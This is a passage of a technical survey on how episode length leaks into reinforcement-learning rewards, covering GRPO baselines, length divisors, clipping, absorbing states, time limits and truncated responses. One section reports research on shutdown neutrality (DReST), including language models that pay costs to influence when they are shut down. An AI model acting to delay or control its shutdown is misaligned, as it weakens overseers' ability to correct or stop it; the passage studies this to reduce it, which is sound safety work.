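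Ordinary runs also drift into the constant-reward state. Fatemi and colleagues show that in a group of N responses with k correct, a correct response has an advantage of √((N − k)/k) and a wrong one has −√(k/(N − k)). The advantage of a correct response therefore shrinks as the model improves and reaches zero when every response is correct. They trained a model with GRPO on eight problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Once the model consistently solved all eight, the policy loss fell to zero and the KL term dominated the loss. If length changes late in a run on easy problems, repeating that stretch with the KL coefficient at zero will show whether the KL penalty is responsible.

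### Using random rewards

Random rewards carry no information about behaviour, but they keep GRPO's advantages nonzero. The trainer can set each episode's reward by coin flip or shuffle the real rewards among the responses to one prompt. Shuffling preserves the number of successes in each group.

Coin-flip rewards don't depend on episode length, so the average update should still be zero even with a length divisor. A run that shows no trend therefore doesn't rule out a leak through the divisor. Random rewards are better at exposing code that treats positive and negative weights differently, mainly clipping.

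Oertell, Zhan and colleagues used random rewards to test training algorithms. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on MATH with four methods. With RLOO and REBEL, accuracy stayed flat under random rewards and improved only under real ones. RLOO uses the average reward of the other responses as its baseline, and REBEL fits the policy to reward differences by regression. With PPO and GRPO, accuracy changed even under random rewards. GRPO improved it with one random seed and reduced it with another.

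Results that move in opposite directions could be random drift. The second experiment, a choice between two options with equal average reward, is more convincing. REINFORCE showed no preference, but GRPO favoured whichever option the starting policy already chose more often. The task has only one step, so length cannot be the cause. If both options have the same distribution of rewards, the group's mean and standard deviation can't create a preference either, so clipping is the likely explanation.

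*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes how PPO-style clipping lets likely tokens gain more probability than unlikely ones. Clipping stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by a set ratio. With a limit of 1.2, a token at 50% can reach 60%, while a token at 1% can only reach 1.2%. If a model's most likely behaviour is to finish quickly, this could shorten its responses, which would look just like leakage.

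Researchers disagree about whether clipping explains the accuracy gains that some models show under random rewards. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that the work proposing this explanation also reported occasional strong runs without clipping, and that *Exploration vs Exploitation* argues that clipping bias is not enough to explain the gains. They also trained two checkpoints of the OLMo-2 language model on identical responses with identical random rewards. The later checkpoint gained more on average, so the starting model matters as well as the algorithm.

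A length test can avoid this dispute. Mao and colleagues point out that clipping has no effect when the old and current probabilities are exactly equal, even if the code has it switched on. The run can therefore be repeated without clipping by making one update per fresh batch and copying the old probabilities from the current policy. If the change in length disappears, clipping or stale data caused it. If it remains, other possible causes include the KL term, filters that discard some episodes, and the optimiser.

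Their results also show that a few seeds can be badly misleading. In one set of 16 runs, the later checkpoint started at 13.5% accuracy and gained 4.5 percentage points on average. Nearly all of that gain came from one run that reached 80%, while the other 15 improved by only about 0.4 points on average. In another experiment with eight seeds, the average gain was 26.8 points, and most of it came from four runs that ended between 59% and 77.5%. Episode length may vary less than accuracy, but two or three seeds are too few to assume so. Plotting every run separately is safer than plotting the mean.

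### Changing only the weighting rule

The remaining test uses the real reward, so it can detect distortion. It starts several runs from one saved checkpoint, including the optimiser's state, and changes only how the code weights episodes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Complete Must an Environment Be to Train a Capable GUI Agent?*, used this design to test two weighting rules in each of two versions of a simulated phone environment, keeping the remaining sequence of tasks the same.

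The same design can test the effect of clipping. Starting from a shared checkpoint, Wang and colleagues made the clipping range a hundred times narrower for the rest of training. This changed final successes from 240 to 238 out of 465 in the full environment, and from 261 to 262 and from 250 to 258 in two simplified environments. The clipping range evidently had little effect on final success in these environments, but a test for length leakage would also need to compare episode lengths.

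A fair comparison has to match the size of the updates. Dividing by length makes gradients smaller, so a run without the divisor may differ only because its updates are larger. Restoring AdamW's state adds another problem because its running estimates of gradient size come from the old rule. If the new rule produces much larger gradients, the first updates will be too large until those estimates adjust. Scaling the weights on episode steps to average 1 under both rules reduces both problems.

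The runs also differ by chance, because each generates its own episodes after the split. Ma and colleagues took an existing training method and replaced a pooled average with one that averages within each action first. They made this change from the start of training and used three seeds. Average success rose by 1.3 points on ALFWorld, 1.4 on WebShop and 2.4 on ScienceWorld. The standard deviations between seeds were 1.1 to 1.5 points, so only the ScienceWorld gain is clearly larger than the noise.

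Even a clear difference between two rules doesn't establish leakage, because they can respond differently to real rewards without either leaking. Both may also share the same leak. Telling these possibilities apart requires the constant-reward test, or constant advantages for GRPO.

### Reading the length curve

Average episode length can change because the policy succeeds more often, even if its successes and failures each stay the same length. On MATH500, a 500-problem test set, Fatemi and colleagues found that a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 3,518 tokens on correct answers and 11,519 on wrong ones. If its accuracy rose from 50% to 80% and those averages stayed fixed, mean length would fall from about 7,500 tokens to 5,100. Plotting length separately for successes and failures, along with the share of truncated episodes, makes this effect easy to see.

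The opposite mistake is to read longer responses as a sign of better reasoning. Fatemi and colleagues trained the same model with PPO on eight problems, and its average response across four benchmarks fell from 6,848 tokens to 3,119 while average accuracy rose from 57.0% to 58.4%. Longer responses may still help on some problems, but an increase in length is evidence of better reasoning only if accuracy falls when the responses are shortened.

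| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter at +1, longer at −1 | Division by length, or stale data | Use fresh episodes, then a constant divisor |
| Longer at +1, shorter at −1 | Reward paid at every step | Pay the constant once per episode |
| Same direction at both signs | KL penalty or entropy bonus | Set each coefficient to zero in turn |
| Different directions across seeds | Random drift | Add seeds and lower the learning rate |
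| GRPO flat under constant reward | Advantages are all zero | Overwrite advantages with +1, then −1 |
| Consistent change under random rewards | Clipping, stale data or episode filters | Make one update per fresh, unfiltered batch |
| Gradient changes when the batch is split differently | Separate normalising of each piece | Divide every piece by the full-batch total |
| Length changes only with real rewards | Distortion, or a real benefit from the new length | Compare weighting rules from one checkpoint |

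## Fixing termination, time limits and per-step rewards

Before changing the environment or the reward, a designer has to decide whether the reward should favor shorter episodes, longer episodes or neither. A delivery robot should finish quickly, a walking robot should stay on its feet, and for some agents length should not matter. A penalty of 1 point per step suits the delivery robot, but it would train the walking robot to fall over, because falling ends the episode and stops the penalties.

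### Putting a price on time

Discounting is a standard way to express a preference for speed. If the reward is 1 for success at the end and 0 for failure, a policy that succeeds with probability q after T steps has an expected discounted return of qγ^T. The discount factor γ therefore sets how much reliability the agent will give up for speed. At γ = 0.99, the agent prefers a route that is 50 steps shorter even if it succeeds only 61% as often. Few designers would knowingly accept that trade. Language-model responses run to thousands of tokens and need a discount factor much closer to 1. At γ = 0.9999, a response that is 2,000 tokens shorter has the higher expected return as long as it is right at least 82% as often.

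Discounting can work well if the discount factor is tuned. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), language models trained on mathematics problems with discounting gave shorter answers than undiscounted models and matched their accuracy, on average over seeds. The researchers tried several discount factors for each model and dataset, and reported the one that gave the shortest answers among those whose training accuracy at least matched the undiscounted run. So a suitable discount factor existed in these cases, but an arbitrary one might not be safe, because the paper's theory predicts that strong discounting favours short answers even when this reduces success.

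*ProCredit* (2026) describes discounting as a "length tax" on agents that act over many turns. A turn that leaves the situation unchanged delays every later reward by one turn, so at γ = 0.95 it reduces the value of those rewards by 5%. If two attempts pass the same checks and both succeed, the longer one gets less credit. In the paper's experiments, discounting shortened trajectories at all three levels of task difficulty. Discounting penalizes useful caution as well as idling. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time without checking its work, a one-turn check has to raise that rate to 94.7% to keep the expected discounted reward the same.

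Most language-model training keeps the discount factor at 1, and Yang and colleagues consider lower values largely unexplored as a light control on length.

### Training an agent to have no preference

An agent that gets more reward by running for longer has a reason to resist shutdown. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) try to remove that reason by training agents to choose at random between episode lengths, while doing as well as they can within the chosen length. Their reward function, Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), reduces the reward for lengths the agent has already chosen often, rather than discounting rewards over time.

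The agent attempts the same task many times in a row and cannot tell which attempt it is on or what it chose before. In their test tasks it collects coins on a small grid. On attempt i, a coin of value c earns

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier attempts of the same length as this one, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could have collected in an episode of this length. Dividing by m stops long episodes from earning more reward just because they offer more coins. The exponent compares how often the agent has chosen this length with how often it would have if it had chosen every length equally often.

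With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, the multiplier on the second attempt is 0.95 for repeating the first length and 1.05 for switching. The effect accumulates over further attempts. Ignoring time discounting, an agent that always collects everything available earns about 19 over 64 attempts if it sticks to one length, and about 67 on average if it picks a length by fair coin toss each time. An agent with a memory could earn about 102 by using one length for the first 32 attempts and the other for the last 32, so the agent must not know what it did in earlier attempts.

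DReST therefore pulls the policy's mix of episode lengths towards an even split, whereas only removing a leak would leave the mix where it started.

Thornley and colleagues tested this in a grid where episodes last 4 steps, or 8 if the agent presses a button. The best coin within reach is worth 2 in a short episode and 3 in a long one. They trained ten agents with DReST and ten default agents whose reward was the value of each coin they collected. Their "neutrality" score is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 1 for a fifty-fifty split and 0 for a fixed choice. Default agents scored 0.20, equivalent to a split of about 97 to 3, and DReST agents scored 0.99. Their "usefulness" score is the share of the available coin value that the agent collects given its chosen length. Default agents scored 0.94 and DReST agents scored 0.90.

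In practice a designer may not know m. When Thornley and colleagues left it out, neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as the reward for one length was between a tenth and ten times the reward for the other. That is a loose standard, since an agent that chooses one of the two lengths 89% of the time still scores 0.5. Averaging the loss within each episode halves the weight of an 8-step episode relative to a 4-step one, which acts like a twofold difference in reward. The result therefore suggests that DReST would limit a leak through such a length divisor without eliminating it.

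In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method beyond a single grid. They trained neural-network agents on 976 grids and tested them on 200 grids derived from designs the agents had never seen. They used PPO and A2C, another algorithm with a learned value network. Neutrality was 0.75 with PPO and 0.77 with A2C. Usefulness was 11% and 18% higher, respectively, than for default agents, perhaps because random choice reduced overfitting. A language model that chose between five written options in similar puzzles scored 0.96 on neutrality and 1.0 on usefulness.

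A later post on the project, *Towards shutdownable agents*, reports a harder test in which language models could pay a cost to influence when shutdown happened. A fully neutral agent would never pay. DReST training reduced the average probability of paying from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. These are large improvements, but both models still paid too often to be reliable.

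Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the method imposes a high "safety tax", because neutral agents give up whatever they could have gained from more time. In the 4-step/8-step grid, an agent that always presses the button can collect 3 points per episode, while one that presses it half the time averages 2.5 at best. Putting more valuable coins beyond the button can make the loss arbitrarily large. The usefulness score doesn't measure this loss, because it compares the agent only with the best performance at the same episode length.

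Thornley and colleagues chose that score deliberately, since an agent that reliably picks the longer episode for the extra coins has the preference they want to remove. They also argue that in the wider world, where outcomes are uncertain, neutral agents would pursue their goals effectively but never sacrifice anything to change the likely timing of their shutdown. They concede that this argument is still somewhat speculative. Thorstad's point holds regardless for tasks that benefit from more time, so DReST seems worth using only if resistance to shutdown is a serious danger, and Thorstad thinks the existing arguments have not established that. A designer who only wants equally good episodes to remain equally likely can remove the leak without using DReST.

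### What a constant reward per step teaches

The total of a per-step reward depends on episode length. If the reward is always positive, the agent learns to keep the episode going, which is called survival bias. If it is always negative, the agent learns to end the episode by whatever means is fastest, which is called termination bias.

Researchers have studied both mainly in adversarial imitation learning. There, a classifier called the discriminator looks at each action in its situation and outputs D, the estimated probability that the action came from the expert. The policy earns more for actions that look like the expert's. Three formulas for turning D into a reward are common:

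| Reward per step | Sign | Value at D = 0.5 | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | always positive | +0.69 | survival |
| log D | always negative | −0.69 | termination |
| log D − log(1 − D) | either | 0 | depends on the classifier |

In their hopping-robot experiment, Kostrikov and colleagues used the always-positive formula and fixed the classifier's output at 0.5, so the robot earned a reward of 0.69 per step whatever it did. Without any demonstrations, it scored around 1,000, which was higher than the score from behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy the expert's actions directly.

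Survival bias can also occur when the classifier works properly. Kostrikov and colleagues describe an expert who moves from state A to state B and then to the goal, and an imitator who steps back from B to A once before finishing. A fully trained classifier outputs 1/2 for the move from A to B, 2/3 for the move to the goal and 0 for the step back, which the expert never takes. At γ = 0.99, the expert's route earns 1.78 and the imitator's earns 2.44. The step back earns nothing, but it lets the imitator collect the A-to-B reward twice.

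Their experiments with a simulated robot arm show the same failure on a larger scale. The arm had to reach a block in as few frames as possible or push one block next to another. With the always-positive reward and no correction for how episodes end, the arm completely failed to learn the expert's behaviour from 600 demonstrations.

Termination bias can make a method look successful. In *Reward Leakage in Imitation Learning*, Dsouza removed the part of the classifier's loss that used expert data, so the classifier learned to output about the same penalty for every image. Agents trained on this penalty quickly learned to solve grid mazes and three-dimensional mazes from images, while the standard method, which used the expert data, failed. Reaching the goal was the only way to end an episode before the time limit, so agents could stop the penalties early only by solving the maze. The same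 approach failed in a room with lava, where touching the lava also ended the episode.

A constant penalty may not explain the whole result. When Dsouza replaced the classifier with truly constant rewards, the agents did not learn, which Dsouza suggests may be due to image inputs, poor tuning or the discount factor. Alternatively, the classifier's penalty may not have been quite constant early in training. Because the classifier received only the agent's own experience, it may have penalised familiar views more than new ones, which would have encouraged exploration. But a constant penalty can be enough in a simple task. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) found that an agent trained with a fixed reward of −0.69 per step reached the goal of an empty room in every test episode.

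These biases also affect comparisons between algorithms. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents on ten control tasks. Episode length varied in five of the tasks, and agents that behaved better usually had longer episodes. The always-positive reward performed much better than the alternatives on these five tasks, but this advantage disappeared with the correction that Kostrikov and colleagues had proposed. The results of earlier studies that tested new methods on such tasks may therefore mostly reflect the sign of the reward.

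### Absorbing states

Standard code treats everything after termination as worth zero. Ending an episode is therefore worse than continuing when every step gives a positive reward, and better when every step gives a penalty. Kostrikov and colleagues correct this by sending the agent into an absorbing state, an extra state it can never leave, and training the classifier to assign that state a reward too. If the expert's episodes tend to end early, the classifier rates the absorbing state as expert-like and gives it a high reward.

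The arithmetic shows why this removes the bias. Suppose every step pays r, including every step in the absorbing state. An episode that lasts T steps is then worth

r(1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1)) + γ^T · r/(1 − γ) = r/(1 − γ)

which doesn't depend on T. With r = 0.69 and γ = 0.99, a 10-step episode and a 100-step episode are both worth 69. Without the absorbing state, they would be worth 6.6 and 44.

The programmer adds an input that is 1 in the absorbing state and 0 elsewhere, and sets all the other inputs to zero once the episode ends. Kostrikov and colleagues found that training was much less stable when they calculated the absorbing state's value directly as r/(1 − γ), so they added absorbing transitions to the stored experience and trained the value network on them. With this correction, the robot arm quickly learned to imitate the human demonstrations.

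Adding absorbing states requires modifying the environment or wrapping it in extra code, which Jena and colleagues point out isn't always possible. Dsouza adds that the extra input for absorbing states is awkward when the agent sees only images.

The more serious problem is that every episode ends in the same absorbing state, whether the agent succeeded or failed. At γ = 0.99, that state counts for as much as 99 ordinary steps, while the episodes in Jena and colleagues' experiments lasted about 10. If expert episodes always end in success, the classifier learns to reward the absorbing state, and this reward can outweigh those from the few steps that distinguish reaching the goal from falling into lava. The classifier could in principle compensate by penalising the fatal last step heavily enough, but its ability to do so is limited.

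### Rewards that can take either sign

Jena and colleagues proposed using log D − log(1 − D), which they call a neutral reward because it can be positive or negative. Their idealised supporting argument assumes a perfect classifier and a reward of R for each expert action. If other actions get a reward of 0, an agent that follows the expert almost to the end and then loops forever earns more than one that finishes, for any discount factor above about 0.62. If other actions get a reward of −R, each loop includes a loss that cancels the gain, so finishing is always better. Finishing is also better than ending the episode early with a non-expert action.

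They tested the idea on five small grid tasks. In Empty, the agent has to reach a goal, and in DoorKey, it must first find a key and unlock a door. The other three tasks can also end in failure. GoToDoor ends when the agent opens any of four doors, but only the red one counts as success. RedBlueDoors ends when the agent opens the blue door, which counts only if the red one is already open. DistShift ends when the agent reaches the goal or enters lava. The table shows success rates over three seeds with 20 test episodes each.

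| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant +0.69 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| −log(1 − D) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Constant −0.69 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| log D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Absorbing states | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

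The two constant rewards isolate the biases. With +0.69, agents never finished a task. With −0.69, they ended episodes as fast as they could. This was enough in the empty room but failed in RedBlueDoors, where the fastest way to end an episode is to open the blue door first. The score for absorbing states on GoToDoor, 0.26, is about what an agent would get by opening the nearest door regardless of colour.

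The neutral reward did best overall, but its lead over log D is modest given only three seeds. The comparison with absorbing states is also not entirely direct, because Jena and colleagues built their own version on PPO, whereas Kostrikov and colleagues used a different algorithm that reuses old experience.

Switching to the neutral reward is the easiest of these remedies because it requires only a change of formula and no access to the environment. However, the reward is neutral only when the classifier's outputs are balanced around 0.5. Early in training, the classifier easily recognises an unskilled policy. If it outputs 0.2, every step gives a reward of −1.39, and the agent again has a reason to end the episode. Kostrikov and colleagues reported this problem with AIRL, an earlier method that uses the same formula, and corrected it with absorbing states. The two remedies can work together.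 Orsini and colleagues found that, among agents with absorbing states, this formula performed best when the demonstrations came from a trained agent, and −log(1 − D) performed best when they came from humans.

### Fixed-length episodes

Even after the bias is corrected, the timing of an episode's end still carries useful information. The documentation for the imitation library objects that absorbing states only ensure that every algorithm can exploit this leak equally well. In MountainCar, a standard task in which a car has to climb a hill, the episode ends at the top. An algorithm with absorbing states can learn from the demonstrations that experts finish early, then reach the top by searching for anything that ends the episode, without learning anything else about the expert.

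The information that leaks through the episode's ending inflates the result of a run meant to measure how well an algorithm learns from demonstrations. The algorithm may do much worse on a real task where the ending doesn't provide this information. The leak is legitimate help if the aim is only to get a car to climb this hill.

The library's recommended solution is to make every episode last the same number of steps, whatever happens in it. For example, a car that reaches the top stays in the simulation until time runs out. The policy then can't control episode length, so neither a per-step reward nor a length divisor can leak.

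The designer can still favour speed by rewarding the agent for each step it spends at the goal. In a 300-step episode, an agent that arrives at step 60 collects that reward for 240 steps, and one that arrives at step 200 collects it for 100. This puts the preference for speed in the reward function, where reviewers can see it.

Agents learn more slowly from fixed-length episodes. In the same example, four fifths of the faster agent's experience comes after it has solved the task, and a walking robot that falls at step 20 spends the rest of the episode on the floor. The library's documentation acknowledges that ending such episodes early usually speeds up training. Dsouza adds that simply disabling termination leaves the available actions unchanged, so it may be unclear what the agent should do after reaching the goal.

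The library's documentation in mid-2026 still describes variable-length episodes as harmful, and the software stops with an error if they are used with adversarial imitation learning or learning from human preferences. Users can override the error. The documentation accepts this for studies of the bias itself, for software tests, and for tasks where the ending reveals little, such as getting a robot to solve a Rubik's cube in episodes that end if it falls over. The check doesn't apply to behavioural cloning, which learns from individual steps and so cannot exploit the end of an episode.

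Language-model training has mostly avoided per-step bias by giving a single, undiscounted reward at the end of each episode. Some agent training now adds rewards along the way, and the safe approach is to tie them to progress. *ProCredit* rewards an agent for passing checks, so the agent can't get more reward by idling.

### Time limits

Fixed-length episodes need a time limit, and most others have one to stop agents that never finish. A limit creates its own distortion if the training code treats it as a real ending. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and γ = 0.99, so that carrying on forever would give a discounted return of −100. An agent that does nothing for the last 10 steps before the limit gets a return of only about −9.6, because the code counts everything after the limit as zero. Waiting for the limit therefore looks much better than it should.

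Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) argue in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that the remedy depends on whether the time limit is part of the task. If it is, the agent should receive the remaining time as an input. Without it, the agent can't distinguish a situation with 100 steps left from the same situation with one step left. In their simplest example, the agent can stay put and earn nothing, or earn 1 point by jumping into a trap where it then loses 1 point per step. The best plan is to wait and jump at the last moment, which the agent can't do without knowing how much time is left.

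If the time limit exists only to keep training episodes short, the code should treat the task as continuing past the limit. It does this by adding the value network's estimate of the rewards still to come, a step known as bootstrapping, which it skips when the task really ends.

This choice leads to three different policies in a grid where one goal is worth 50, another is worth 20, each move gives a reward of -1, and episodes stop after three steps. An agent that observes the time goes to the nearest goal if it can get there in time and otherwise stays where it is. An agent trained with bootstrapping heads for the goal worth 50, however far away it is. An agent trained with standard code heads for the nearest goal even when it has no time to reach it.

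The simulated hopping robot shows the drawback of using each remedy on the wrong kind of task. When its input included the remaining time, the robot learned to throw itself forward just before the limit. This gains distance if the episode ends there, but otherwise the robot falls over. With bootstrapping, a robot trained on 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps, but it would not have learned the final leap, which is worth points in a timed contest.

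Bootstrapping also made training more robust when the algorithm reused old experience. In a grid with a 200-step limit, standard code learned much more slowly as the store of past experience grew, but with bootstrapping the size of the store made almost no difference.

Correct bootstrapping requires a flag that records why each episode stopped, but Dsouza lists this flag among the ways reward information can leak in imitation learning. A reasonable compromise is to use the flag in the value calculation but withhold it from the classifier that produces the reward.

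Bootstrapping also depends on accurate value estimates at the time limit, and these are poor for situations the agent has rarely experienced. Pardo and colleagues recommend starting episodes from varied positions so that the agent encounters more of these situations. GRPO has no value network to supply an estimate, so it needs a different remedy for truncated language-model responses.

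## Setting the baseline and selecting episodes

Padding every language-model response to a fixed length would waste most of the computation, so language-model training usually has to address leakage through the weights it gives episodes. If the baseline equals an episode's reward, as in GRPO under constant reward, the episode's weight is zero, whatever the code then divides by. This also stops random drift, because there are no updates to accumulate.

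But because prompts differ in difficulty, a baseline that is right on average can be wrong for every prompt, and then the leak returns. It can also return when the code drops some episodes after computing the weights, because the weights of the dropped episodes may have been cancelling those of the rest.

### One prompt always solved, one never solved

Suppose the agent chooses between 2 steps and 8. Half the episodes come from a prompt it always solves and half from one it never solves, regardless of length. The policy has a separate parameter for each prompt and initially chooses either length with equal probability. The code uses the per-episode average. The table gives the expected update under several baselines, with positive numbers favouring the 2-step episode.

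| Baseline | Solved prompt | Unsolved prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.094 | 0 |
| Batch mean, 0.5 | 0.047 | −0.047 |
| Mean of the prompt's own group | 0 | 0 |
| Mean of the other responses in the group | 0 | 0 |
| Critic that predicts 0.3 everywhere | 0.066 | −0.028 |
| Critic that has learned both prompts | 0 | 0 |

With the batch mean as the baseline, solved episodes have a weight of 0.5/T and unsolved ones −0.5/T. The update is therefore 0.25 × 0.5 × (1/2 − 1/8) = 0.047 on the solved prompt and −0.047 on the unsolved prompt. If a prompt's solve rate q is the same at every episode length, the update is 0.094 × (q − b), where b is the baseline.

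If the two prompts shared a single parameter, these pushes would initially cancel. But a language model can usually distinguish easy prompts from hard ones, so it can learn to give shorter responses to easy prompts and longer responses to hard ones. Average length might barely change. A plot of length against difficulty would suggest that the model thinks more about hard problems, even though the extra length does not increase the reward.

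The group mean and the leave-one-out mean (the average of the other responses) avoid this because they compare a response only with others to the same prompt. For length, the choice between them hardly matters:

Rᵢ − mean of the others = G/(G − 1) × (Rᵢ − group mean)

With 16 responses per prompt, leave-one-out weights are 7% larger and otherwise identical.

A shared baseline avoids having to sample several responses to each prompt and wait for the slowest, as a group mean requires. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two. One run sampled one response to each of 128 prompts, subtracted the batch mean and averaged within each response, which is the leaky combination in the table. The other sampled four responses to each of 32 prompts and subtracted each prompt's own mean. The batch mean was ahead by 0.43 percentage points over 30 evaluations on competition mathematics,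 but the group mean was ahead by 0.22 over the last seven. Both gaps are smaller than the typical change between consecutive checkpoints, so the shared baseline reduced accuracy little, if at all. However, accuracy doesn't measure whether lengths diverged between easy and hard problems, and the test was a mild one because the model initially solved every training problem between 20% and 80% of the time.

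Dividing by a constant removes this leak without groups. The weights of +0.5 and −0.5 then don't depend on length, so they cancel within each prompt even though the baseline is wrong for both.

Hu and colleagues recommend the per-episode average for a different reason. With a batch-mean baseline, it makes the weights sum to zero over the batch. With the same baseline, a pooled average makes them sum to the covariance of reward and length divided by the mean length, so negative weights dominate if failures run longer than successes. But a zero sum over the batch isn't enough to prevent a leak, as the two prompts show.

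Their experiment is harder to dismiss. They continued training a tool-using model from one checkpoint, once with the per-episode average and once with the pooled average, for about 150 updates each. Responses stayed near 2,500 tokens with the per-episode average. With the pooled average, they grew from 2,573 to 3,947 tokens, and the share that hit the token limit rose from 18.8% to 45.3%. The real rewards differed, so this isn't constant-reward leakage. The effective-reward identity doesn't predict it either, since the pooled update should roughly follow the true policy gradient, which shouldn't favour running out of tokens. The cause may be something the identity leaves out, such as stale data or overly large negative updates.

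### Critics and rescaled advantages

A learned critic, such as PPO's value network, needs only one response per prompt, but it has to learn before it can protect against leakage. It may learn the overall success rate before it learns to tell prompts apart, and during that period it acts much like a batch mean.

Suppose every episode earns 1 and the critic starts by predicting 0. The first update then contains the full leak of 0.094. If the critic's error shrinks by 1% per update, the total leak over the run equals that of about 100 updates at full strength. With a learning rate of 0.1, this raises the short episode's share from 50% to about 71% on the average path. The share then stays there, because an accurate critic prevents further leakage but doesn't undo its earlier effect.

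An untrained critic can also cause problems when the divisor is constant. At λ = 1, the code subtracts only the critic's estimate for the situation before each action, which is a valid baseline however inaccurate it is. At lower settings, the critic's estimates for later situations partly replace the reward. With λ = 0 and no discounting, an untrained critic might output 0.3 once the agent has entered the short episode and 0.1 once it has entered the long one. The difference acts as an extra reward of 0.2 for choosing the short episode, and the update is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. Another random initialisation might favour the long episode, so this would look like drift across seeds. Training the critic for a while before changing the policy reduces both problems.

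Group baselines can turn tiny reward differences into large advantages when the code also divides by the group's standard deviation. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, consider a prompt on which every response is correct and a small length penalty spreads the rewards evenly between 1 − α and 1. The shortest response has an advantage of (α/2)/(α/√12) = √3 for any α > 0, so a penalty of 0.001 gives it the same advantage as a penalty of 0.1. In their experiment, this rescaling quickly reduced both response length and accuracy. Dividing by the standard deviation can likewise amplify any small bonus or scoring quirk that varies with length.

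### Training only on successes or only on failures

In rejection sampling, also called filtered fine-tuning, a model generates responses and is trained to imitate the ones that succeed. Every success has the same positive weight, and every failure has a weight of zero. Training only on failures gives each failure a weight of −1 and each success a weight of zero.

With a constant divisor, neither method leaks reward through episode length. The first method has an effective reward of R and the second has R − 1. These differ by a constant, so on average both updates follow the gradient of the success rate. With a length divisor, the effective rewards become R/T, which favours short successes, and (R − 1)/T, which favours long failures. Neither method keeps any weights of the opposite sign to offset these biases.

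The leak is larger if the model trains to convergence on each set of successes. Suppose both routes in the 2-step/8-step example always succeed and the model initially takes each half the time. Under the per-episode average, choosing the short route counts four times as much as choosing the long one, so the best fit takes the short route 80% of the time. A second round of sampling and fitting raises this to 94%. If the code sums the loss instead, the best fit keeps the even split.

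*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) compares GRPO with two simpler methods on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The first method imitated only correct answers. The second also made wrong answers less likely, with fixed weights of +0.5 for correct answers and −0.5 for wrong ones. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, correct answers became slightly longer under GRPO and the second method, while wrong answers first became shorter and then much longer. Under the first method, correct answers stayed roughly the same length, and wrong answers were about as long as correct ones. The first method was also less accurate, at 53.6%, compared with 65.9% for the second and 71.4% for GRPO.

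They blame spreading each response's advantage evenly over its tokens and dividing by length. The arithmetic partly supports this explanation. Fixed weights of ±0.5 amount to a baseline of 0.5, and the model solved almost nothing at first. They sampled five responses per prompt and skipped prompts on which all five had the same outcome, so an early batch would contain many groups with one success and four failures. The average weight in such a group is −0.3, which favours longer responses. But the divisor should also have shortened responses in the success-only run, where it had no obvious effect. They never ran the comparison without the divisor, so they haven't isolated the cause.

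Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, come closer to doing so. They computed GRPO's advantages from all responses as usual, then removed either the successes or the failures before updating the model. They repeated both runs with the unbiased version of GRPO that Liu, Chen and colleagues proposed, which omits division by response length and by standard deviation.

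No response lengths were reported for these runs, so the nearest substitute is how much accuracy a model loses when the evaluation limit falls from 32,768 tokens to 8,192. On AIME 2024, the 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 5.3 points after training on failures and 3.8 after training on successes, a gap of 1.5 points. With the unbiased loss, it lost 4.9 and 3.7, a gap of 1.2. On AMC 2023, an easier competition, the gap shrank from 2.4 points to 1.7. If this measure tracks length, most of the difference came from something other than the two divisors. The original model lost 9.6 points on AIME, so even training on failures seems to have made responses shorter. This is perhaps because the failures included responses cut off at the 8,192-token training limit.

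That other cause may be the token that ends a response. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, a 2025 study that also used Countdown, found that dividing by the group's standard deviation made responses grow faster. The growth also appeared in a run with only the negative advantages, but not in one with only the positive ones. Early in training, the model earned a reward of either 0 or 0.1, and the division turned that small difference into large negative weights. These lowered the probability of the end token until the model kept writing after it had given its answer. An equal negative weight on every token shouldn't have this effect on average, but a few large updates can cause it before the effects average out.

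Discarding failures causes problems beyond its effect on length. When Hu and colleagues removed the negative advantages from their tool-using model, accuracy was 9.8% instead of 36.2%, and the model stopped calling its tool. A bias towards shorter episodes could explain this, since tool calls use tokens. However, the model also stopped calling the tool in their ordinary GRPO run, which kept both positive and negative advantages, so discarding failures can't be the only cause.

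### Responses that reach the limit

A response that reaches the token limit usually has no final answer, so its true reward is unknown. Some projects drop these responses from the loss to avoid punishing reasoning that might have succeeded. That sounds neutral, but suppose every episode that finishes within a limit L has the weight c and the code drops the rest. The average weight is then c · P(T ≤ L), and the expected update is

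c ∇P(T ≤ L)

A positive c pushes the model to finish in time, and a mask can hide this pressure. If c is negative, the model learns to overrun, because only episodes that finish are punished.

A baseline helps only if the code computes it from the right episodes. Suppose the 2-step/8-step example has a limit of 5 steps, so the 8-step episode never finishes. Both episodes would earn 1 without the limit, the group is large, and the divisor is constant.

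| Treatment of truncated episodes | Weight of 2-step episode | Weight of 8-step episode | Update |
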